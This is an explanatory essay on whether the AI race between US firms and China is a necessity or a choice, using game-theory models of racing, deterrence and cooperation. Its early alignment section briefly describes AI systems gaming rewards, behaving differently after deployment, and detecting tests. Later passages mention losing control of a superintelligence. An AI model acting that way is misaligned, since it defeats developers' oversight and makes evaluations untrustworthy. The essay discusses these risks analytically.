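# Is the race to build advanced AI a necessity or a choice?

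## What does it mean to say that an AI race is unavoidable?

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The competitors are a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, and, in a looser sense, the governments of the United States and China. Officials and company heads often say that they have no choice about the pace, because if they do not build advanced AI quickly, a rival will. This is a stronger claim than saying that a company would profit from hurrying or that a country would be wise to hurry. Racing here means setting the pace of AI development mainly to finish before a rival, and being less cautious as a result. The necessity claim is that a company or government has no acceptable alternative to racing.

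### What the companies are building

People usually think of the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The next step would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could then do the same. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how fast it would be, and sceptics doubt that it would happen at all.

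The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the work of extending them. In the United States, frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are among the firms trying to match them. All of them depend on compute, meaning the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. For at least a decade, deep learning, the dominant method in the field, has turned ever larger amounts of data and compute into steadily better performance. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is one reason the AI race has a military side.

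Racing carries risks because of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Even a system that behaves well in training may do so for hidden reasons, and may behave differently once people use it. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. Rendall and his co-authors write that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safe AGI.

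### Companies and states

AI companies compete for customers, investment and staff, as companies in other industries do, and a firm that falls behind can recover. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), observes that the leading laboratories change places in the rankings from month to month. If rushing makes the products dangerous, a government can impose the same safety rule on every firm in its territory, so that no firm loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying.

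Regulation can sometimes stop rivals from undercutting one another on safety, but Rendall and colleagues point out that this becomes hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. No authority stands above the United States and China to impose such rules. States also fear worse things than lost sales, and they can respond with espionage, sabotage and, at the extreme, war.

Companies can blur the line between the two contests. When an American firm warns that a domestic rule would let China win, it presents a problem that Washington could solve by law as one that it cannot. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has argued this way against rules on the use of copyrighted material. The warning may sometimes be right, since a rule that binds only American firms leaves Chinese ones free. But the firm would still have to show that the rule would make the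 United States lose its lead, and that the lead matters.

### The claim in official words

American officials have made the claim in at least three ways, each with a different prize. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The model is the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, and the prize is a single capability that a country either has or lacks.

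The Trump administration set a wider goal in July 2025. The official web page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the line "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan's introduction, as quoted in The Hill, says that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. These benefits come in degrees, so the country with the second-largest ecosystem gets some of them too. The plan also calls for investment in controlling AI systems and making them robust, so its drafters saw some value in caution.

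Trump's own version, from September 2026, is the shortest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't define winning. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presents it as a rejection of warnings about AI, which by then included an essay on pacing by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that, about a week later, the president declared that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed global leader.

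Trump administration officials have described the race in different ways. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the race against China a "business strategy", Axios (2025) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said of military AI that "speed wins". By June 2026, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), supporters of rapid AI development were arguing in public over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead, which means they were already treating the pace as something to weigh.

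### Six premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, philosophers who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it with some care. They identify four assumptions, the first four in the list below, that support the claim that a state should race. To show that a state must race, the argument needs two more assumptions, which rule out the obvious alternatives.

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
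3. It matters greatly who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI, or will.
5. An actor that slowed down alone would forfeit its lead.
6. No agreement to slow down together could be checked.

Together, these premises make a serious argument. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state will use AGI to entrench its rule over the world. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses for safety's sake, its people could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If a hostile power were close to such a position, and only speed could stop it, few governments would wait. But the conclusion needs all six premises, and if one fails, how much of the conclusion still holds depends on which one it is.

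If AI gives no country a decisive strategic advantage, the race has no finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody runs a GDP race. A country that fell behind in AI would lose income and influence, but its rivals could not dominate it, and it could catch up. Arbel and Tokson believe this is the actual situation. They conclude that an American lead in AI is worth having just as a lead in any other global industry is, and that Washington should weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI as it does for medicines or cars. Countries would still have a reason to compete under these conditions, but not regardless of the consequences.

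The premise that it matters who wins assumes that the winner will control what it builds. Few American officials would be indifferent between American and Chinese control of AGI, but a hasty winner might build a superintelligence that it cannot align. The system itself might then end up in control, and the winner's nationality would hardly matter. The premise therefore has to include a stronger claim, that losing is worse than the added danger of hurrying. Hegseth has asserted this, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but nobody has measured either danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the opposite possibility, that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's supremacy.

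The claim that racing is necessary holds only if a rival will race whatever anyone else does. If no rival is racing, there is no need to hurry. If a rival is racing only because it sees the other side racing, each side is hurrying because the other is, and both could stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say how one should act against a rival that would race regardless, because they think no real actor is certain to race.

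How much a developer loses by slowing down alone depends on the size of its lead. A developer with a year's lead can stop for two months to fix a safety problem and stay in first place, but one with a two-week lead cannot. Some advocates of racing rely on the leader being able to slow down for a while without losing the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead of China, wanted "a healthy lead" partly so that the country could "cash in" some of it for work on alignment.

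Finally, if rivals could check each other's compliance, they could slow down together, and a race would mean that they had failed to negotiate or preferred not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they concede that if states cannot cooperate and AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, racing looks like one of the few ways left for a state to protect itself. The other way they name is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead. They expect deterrence to be temporary at best and perhaps unstable.

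The claim that the race is unavoidable requires all six premises to be true, which can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 26 per cent. These figures only illustrate the point, because the premises are not independent (a government that believes in a decisive advantage is more likely to race for one). A government might still reasonably race because of a one-in-four chance that a rival will come to dominate it, but that would be a choice, made by weighing the dangers of racing against the dangers of not racing.

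Advocates of speed also have reasons that do not involve a rival. AGI might cure diseases and raise incomes, and people would rather have those benefits early. Alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study, and may later want such systems to do part of the research. These are arguments that fast development is good, but they would apply equally to a country with no competitors, so they cannot show that competition forces anyone to develop AI quickly.

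### How soon?

Views in 2026 on when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because people define it differently. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that year that AI already has human-level intelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks at 50 per cent by 2047, but they add that estimates have since moved much closer and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The Review Commission used a stricter definition than most, an AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A late date would not refute the claim that the race is necessary, but it would make racing less urgent. If AGI were twenty years away, a lead of a few months could change hands many times before it mattered, and governments would have time to legislate, negotiate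 and test ways of checking an agreement. An early date would bring the reward for winning nearer but leave less time for work on alignment. The view that AGI has already arrived is the hardest to reconcile with the necessity claim. No country dominates the others today, so AGI in that modest sense evidently brings no decisive advantage, and the race must be for more advanced AI.

### Three kinds of constraint

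A person who says "I have no choice" may be referring to any of three kinds of constraint. A physical constraint holds regardless of what anyone wants or expects. A strategic constraint binds an actor only because of what others do, or what the actor expects them to do. A self-imposed constraint binds an actor only while it keeps a goal, commitment or belief that it could change.

A baker says she has to get up at three every morning, for three different reasons. Her dough needs hours to rise, and she can't shorten that by much. She opens at six because the bakery across the street does and would otherwise take her early customers; if it opened at seven, so could she. She also wants to open a second shop by spring, so she feels unable to lose even a few of those customers. If both bakers changed their plans, only the time the dough needs would stay the same.

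The supply of chips and electricity is a physical constraint on AI. It limits how fast a developer can go but cannot by itself make anyone hurry, so the pressure to race must come from rivals or from the developer's own aims. Constraints are strategic when they depend on what others do, such as whether another country is racing, whether it would overtake a leader that slowed down, and whether it would admit inspectors. The goal of "dominance" in the AI Action Plan is self-imposed, because a government that only wanted to avoid being dominated could accept a rough tie.

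A constraint that one government imposes on itself also constrains its rival. Washington could give up the goal of dominance, but Beijing cannot make that choice for it and has to plan around the goal. The same is true in reverse, so each government can sincerely say that the other leaves it no choice. Arbel and Tokson describe a feedback loop in which each side takes the other's new spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spends more in reply, which then looks like proof that the race was real. Whether either side could safely stop first depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes, which game theorists record in payoff tables.

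## When does game theory say that rivals must race?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist lists what each side can do, gives each side a payoff for every combination of choices, and works out each side's best choice. The payoffs cover everything a government cares about, so a low number can stand for a lost market, a lost war or a dead population. If racing has a higher payoff than holding back whatever the rival does, a government that accepts those payoffs can fairly say it has no acceptable alternative. Most of the dispute is therefore about the payoffs, and quite small changes in them can change which choice is best.

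### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a payoff table before arguing against it. Two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, because the winner dominates the loser.

If its rival holds back, a country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

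Game theory says that rivals must race when they face a prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each has a reason to break the promise.

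Showing that a race would be more dangerous does not necessarily remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the dangers are greater than advocates of racing admit, and they lower each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by not racing, so neither country has a reason to drop out.

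The danger would have to be much greater to change a country's choice in this way. If both countries racing were worse than living under the rival, the payoff when both race would fall below 0, and the game would become chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A country that was sure its rival would race should then hold back. But chicken is still dangerous, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never swerve.

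Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their table twice more. They first lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Racing and holding back now have the same payoff against a restrained rival. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might reduce the risk of war. With this change, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too.

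The table below sets out the payoffs in all four of their versions, followed by a fifth that changes only the lone racer's payoff.

| Version | Both hold back | Lone racer | Lone holdout | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The same, with a more dangerous race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
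| The same, with a smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Borderline |
| The same, with gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| Variation: a still smaller prize, no gains from cooperation | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare if the other won't. In the AI version, it is enough that racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint, as in the last row, where the lone racer gets 2. The payoff for cooperation doesn't have to be 5, which a sceptic might consider too optimistic.

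A lone racer could do that badly even if it finished first. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan for American victory seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war as the United States approached superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. The winner might also lose control of its own system. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more generally that going fast is not clearly in a side's own interest. She concedes that this is hard to get across, because the people involved say they are racing and are plainly going fast. But what they say and do shows only what they believe about the payoffs.

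A stag hunt has two stable outcomes. If both countries hold back, neither gains by starting to race, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Which outcome the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. With the payoffs in the last row of the table, holding back yields 3q on average, since it yields 3 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise. Racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when 3q is more than 1 + q, or when q is more than one half. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, q only has to be more than one third. These fractions don't estimate how much trust Washington or Beijing needs, because the two philosophers intend their numbers only to rank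 the outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever it believes about the other. In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on those beliefs, so a speech about winning the race can do real damage by making the other side expect less cooperation. Racing has the same effect, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will race, and a rival that expects this has a sound reason to race too.

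### What the danger does to the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum choose their payoffs by judgement. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build theirs from four quantities, which makes it easier to see what would have to change to produce a different game.

Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from managing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance, x, of being first, but x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which covers misuse of AI, loss of control over it and conflict between great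 powers.

Suppose that the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while one that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the advantage of hurrying, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by what being first is worth. If this advantage is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. It has the structure of a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

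Now suppose the rival is certain to accelerate. The country then suffers c whatever it does, because one accelerating country is enough to create the danger. Since c is the same either way, only the advantage of hurrying affects the choice. So in the RAND model, the country does better to accelerate, however terrible c is.

An example illustrates both cases. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so that the advantage of hurrying is 20. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 60. With c at 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 70, more than the baseline's 60, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, a country that accelerates alone expects only 50, one that holds back alone expects 10, and each expects 30 if both accelerate. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is more than two thirds. In general, that chance must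 exceed the advantage of hurrying divided by c. With c at 100, it must exceed only one fifth, so countries need less trust to hold back when the danger is greater.

This calculation depends on both countries seeing the same danger, as Abraham and colleagues assume. They say a fuller model should include differing perceptions, among other complications, and this one strengthens the case for racing. Suppose that one government puts c at 30 and its rival puts it at 10. The more confident government believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it accelerates. The more fearful one foresees this and expects a payoff of 10 if it holds back and 30 if it accelerates, so it accelerates too. One government that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to start a race, and the other can truthfully say that the race was forced on it. The more fearful government could still try to change its rival's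 mind about the danger. Abraham and colleagues think that cooperation needs a shared view of the risks and a way for each side to check what the other is doing.

### Choosing more than once

Developing AGI takes years, and governments can change course along the way. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from the lesser AI systems they build. The countries could follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each keeps to the baseline unless the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently.

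In the example with c at 10, where a single choice leads to a race, each country can expect 60 if both keep to the rule. This and the following figures leave out the earnings along the way. A country that cheats can expect 70 if AGI arrives in the same round, before the rival reacts. If it doesn't arrive, both countries accelerate from then on and the cheat can expect only 50. When the chance of AGI in any one round is 10 per cent, cheating yields 52 on average, less than the 60 from keeping to the rule. Cheating becomes the better choice when that chance is more than one half.

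A round is the time it takes the other side to notice cheating and respond. Two countries that could detect cheating within a month could keep a bargain that would collapse if detection took three years. The bargain also weakens as AGI comes closer, because a country that cheats is more likely to build it before anyone can punish the cheating. Earnings from better products along the way can also make cheating worthwhile. In the same example, with a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, an extra gain of about 9 in the round when a country cheated would be enough.

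Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI. If both countries hold back by keeping to the baseline, one of them still wins the race, more safely, and takes the larger prize. The model can show why rivals might agree to be careful, but it doesn't include outcomes in which they pause and nobody builds AGI, or in which they build it together.

They also assume that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, though they acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game. Suppose that c is 30 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then expects 10 if it holds back and 0 if it accelerates. With the other numbers as before, holding back is now best whatever the rival does. So whether a country must race when its rival does depends partly on an empirical question, whether a second racer makes a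 disaster more likely. It probably does if having a close competitor makes the first racer careless.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure with any number of teams. Each team chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's level of caution is the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1, and each other team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

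Each team gives up caution until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, the chance of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and µ is the range over which skill varies. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. With µ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five.

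When the two bitter rivals in this example learn how skilled they both are, the risk rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. A leader that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to drop precautions to stay in front. This weakens the case for openness between rivals. But the teams in the model learn about each other's skill, whereas an inspector under a treaty would mainly learn whether each side was keeping to agreed limits. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

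In this model, more teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of competitors matters. It models firms that compete to develop AGI and identifies a critical number of them. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer of them than this number, but when there are more, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers, rules about resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can improve outcomes under some conditions, but these remedies suit firms under one government rather than rival states.

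### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) also examines a race that its own participants expect to leave them worse off. Tan, a finance researcher, starts from the effect that appears in the RAND model when the rival is certain to accelerate. A danger that strikes both sides equally does not affect the choice between going first and waiting. He concludes that once a race has begun, no catastrophe, however large, will deter either side.

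In his model two countries are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. The prize is worth V. The leader, meaning the country that deploys, pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is safe, in which case the follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
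- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

Both lines contain the term (1 − p)D because the follower suffers from the leader's disaster as much as the leader does. Setting the two payoffs equal shows how large the prize must be before a country would rather lead than follow. The shared loss cancels, leaving V = I/((1 − 2S)p), which Tan calls the pre-emption threshold.

A country could instead ask how large the prize V must be for deployment to benefit it at all. The leader's payoff is above zero only if V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). D does not cancel out of this survival threshold.

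Suppose that the cost is 10, the follower gets nothing, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 200 in damage to each side. The pre-emption threshold is then 20 and the survival threshold is 220. If the prize is worth anything between those figures, each country would rather deploy than be second, although it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the damage doubles to 400, the survival threshold rises to 420 but the pre-emption threshold stays at 20, so the region grows and neither country has more reason to hold back.

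According to Tan, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race only in what happens to the side that waits. A country that refrains from a first strike survives, so its payoff for waiting is about zero, and the loss it would suffer by attacking counts fully against attacking. With the same numbers, the prize for a successful first strike would have to be more than 220 before striking made sense.

Tan believes that the United States and China are already in the suicide region. His evidence is that safety teams have closed, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, and that the race sped up while researchers were warning of extinction. This fits his theory, but we would see the same things if the people in charge thought the danger was small or mainly wanted profits. He doesn't estimate the prize, the loss or the chance of safe AI, and without those figures nobody can tell which side of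 the survival threshold a country is on.

### The saviour premium

A country is under more pressure to race when it thinks it is more careful than its rival, because waiting would leave deployment to someone more likely to cause a disaster. With S at zero, the advantage of leading over following becomes pV − I plus D multiplied by the difference between the two countries' chances of safe AI. Tan calls that added term the saviour premium. It makes D matter to the comparison again, and a larger D now favours speed.

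If a country thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of building safe AI and its rival has a 48 per cent chance, a loss of 200 gives a premium of 4 and lowers the pre-emption threshold from 20 to 12. A loss of 400 lowers the threshold to 4. If the country thinks its rival's chance is only 40 per cent, it should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing, to keep the rival from deploying first. The people who fear AI most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than others.

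Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of three AI companies. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's founding of xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned competitors, and the claim by Sam Altman of OpenAI that only a democratic, American-led AGI can guard against an authoritarian one. They can't all be running the safest company. If each overrates his own precautions, the premium is partly illusory but still speeds up the race.

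### Changing the payoffs

Tan expects little from voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. He proposes two changes that would, the first of which is a liability that falls on the leader alone. Because the follower doesn't pay it, the liability doesn't cancel out, so it raises the pre-emption threshold. In the example, a liability of 400 for a disaster would raise the threshold from 20 to 420, which is also the point at which the two countries together would break even, counting the losses of both. For the threshold to match that point in general, the liability must be twice the loss that each side would suffer.

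Nobody could collect such a sum after an extinction, so the leader would have to put the money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond beforehand. It would forfeit the money if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but he argues that a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. If the rivals were the United States and China, both governments would have to agree on who held the money.

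His other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of half, being first would bring no advantage and the pre-emption threshold would become infinite. In the example, a follower's share of 25 per cent raises the threshold only from 20 to 40, but a share of about 48 per cent is enough to raise it to 420. Tan would guarantee the share through a windfall clause, an earlier proposal that he adapts into a treaty for distributing the profits of AGI. But his model gives the winner complete domination over everyone else, so the winner could refuse to pay, and a follower that foresaw this would not be reassured by the treaty. Prize-sharing would work better if the winner remained dependent on others, but then the pressure to be first would already be weaker.

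Tan thinks a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race either, unless it led governments to adopt measures like these. It would persuade everyone that D is large, but D does not affect the pre-emption threshold.

### If the rival might wait

The cancellation happens because Tan compares leading with following, leaving out the case in which neither country deploys. The calculation that follows extends his model by adding that case, and he does not reach this result himself.

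Suppose the prize in the same example is worth 100, which is well inside the suicide region. A country that deploys can expect 50 from the prize, minus 100 for the shared danger and 10 for the cost, for a total of −60. If its rival deploys instead, it can expect −100. Leading is better than following, as Tan says. But if nobody deploys, both countries get 0, which is better than either of those outcomes.

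Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if the country waits. Waiting is then worth −100r and deploying is worth −60, so deploying is better only when r is more than 0.6. If the shared loss, D, doubles from 200 to 400, waiting is worth −200r and deploying −160, so r must be more than 0.8. As D grows, this threshold approaches 1, so a large enough danger deters the country unless its rival is certain to deploy. A warning disaster would also help, since a country that raised its estimate of D from 200 to 400 would need much stronger evidence that its rival would deploy before it deployed itself.

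These figures assume that a country that decides to deploy always deploys first. If both countries decided to deploy and each were equally likely to be first, deploying would prevent the rival's deployment only half the time. With D at 200, r would then have to be more than 0.75.

The extended game is a stag hunt, and it follows the same rule as the RAND model. Waiting is best when the probability that the rival waits is higher than the gain from going first divided by the shared loss, which here is 40/100, or 40 percent. Much of the two models' apparent disagreement about whether danger restrains a race comes from what each assumes about the rival.

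The extended model still has a saviour premium, but a weaker one. If a country puts its own chance of building safe AI at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, then with D at 200 it should deploy once r is more than 0.5, compared with 0.6 for equally careful rivals. The threshold for r still rises with D, but it levels off at about 0.83. So however great the danger, a country that distrusts its rival's precautions may rush to deploy even when it isn't certain that the rival will.

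A defender of Tan could fairly reply that a rival that waits this year may deploy next year, and that over a long enough period the chance that it deploys at some point may come close to 1. But waiting also has a benefit in Tan's own model, because he assumes that the chance of safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the example, deployment breaks even once that chance reaches 70 per cent. If the first two years of research had raised it from zero to 50 per cent, it would reach 70 per cent after about another year and a half under his formula. The country therefore needs to judge only whether its rival will deploy within that year and a half, not whether it will ever deploy.

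Tan says he leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys because his model starts with the race under way, when "the opponent's acceleration is the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred." Abraham and colleagues, he writes, model the time before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate. In his model, a country that waits loses its sovereignty if the rival's AI works and faces ruin if it doesn't.

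This is a fair description of a rival that can't or won't stop. But the evidence of a race, such as spending, hiring and new models, is about development, while the decision in Tan's model is whether to deploy a system that may well destroy both sides. A rival could be developing AGI as fast as it can and still refuse to deploy it, since it would face the same expected loss of 60. Its choice would depend on how dangerous it believes AGI to be, how much it wants to win, and what it expects the other side to do. A government can use game theory to work out how likely its rival's deployment has to be before it should deploy first, but to estimate how likely that deployment actually is, it needs evidence of what the rival is building and why.

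## Is anyone else racing, and towards what?

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but arguments for racing are nearly always about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China is in the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

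*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the strong version of the story, which assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could eventually hold its lead indefinitely. He finds it plausible that AI will one day make such a lead possible, but he disputes that China is trying to get there first.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were less sweeping in an earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage*. They treated race talk and an actual race as separate dangers that could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. But they also wrote that the talk reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it aimed for global leadership in AI.

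### Who promotes the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has invoked a race with China to push for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote a companion article for Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws much of its evidence from the paper.

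In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times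 and cite it in support of every proposal.

Companies also use the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, because he fears that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, replies that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The existence of a race doesn't settle which of them is right about chips.

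This history shows who raised the alarm and what they stood to gain, but it is weaker evidence that officials would have acted differently without the industry. Transformer links the 2022 controls on chip exports partly to Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human survival at Oxford and had no product to sell. The magazine discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for work at two of the research organisations the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's views. A company that profits from a warning may still be right, so whether the premise is true depends on what China is doing.

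### What Beijing says it wants

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which a country could do without building AGI. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and ease the pressures of a changing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the commitment may be even weaker than an English reader would assume.

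Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They reported that most of the country's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close. According to Transformer, the government had also made no concerted effort to centralise compute by the spring of 2026, although a large state project to build AGI would need to. The lack of such an effort is better evidence than the wording of the government's plans, because it is easier to leave AGI out of a document than to build it without chips.

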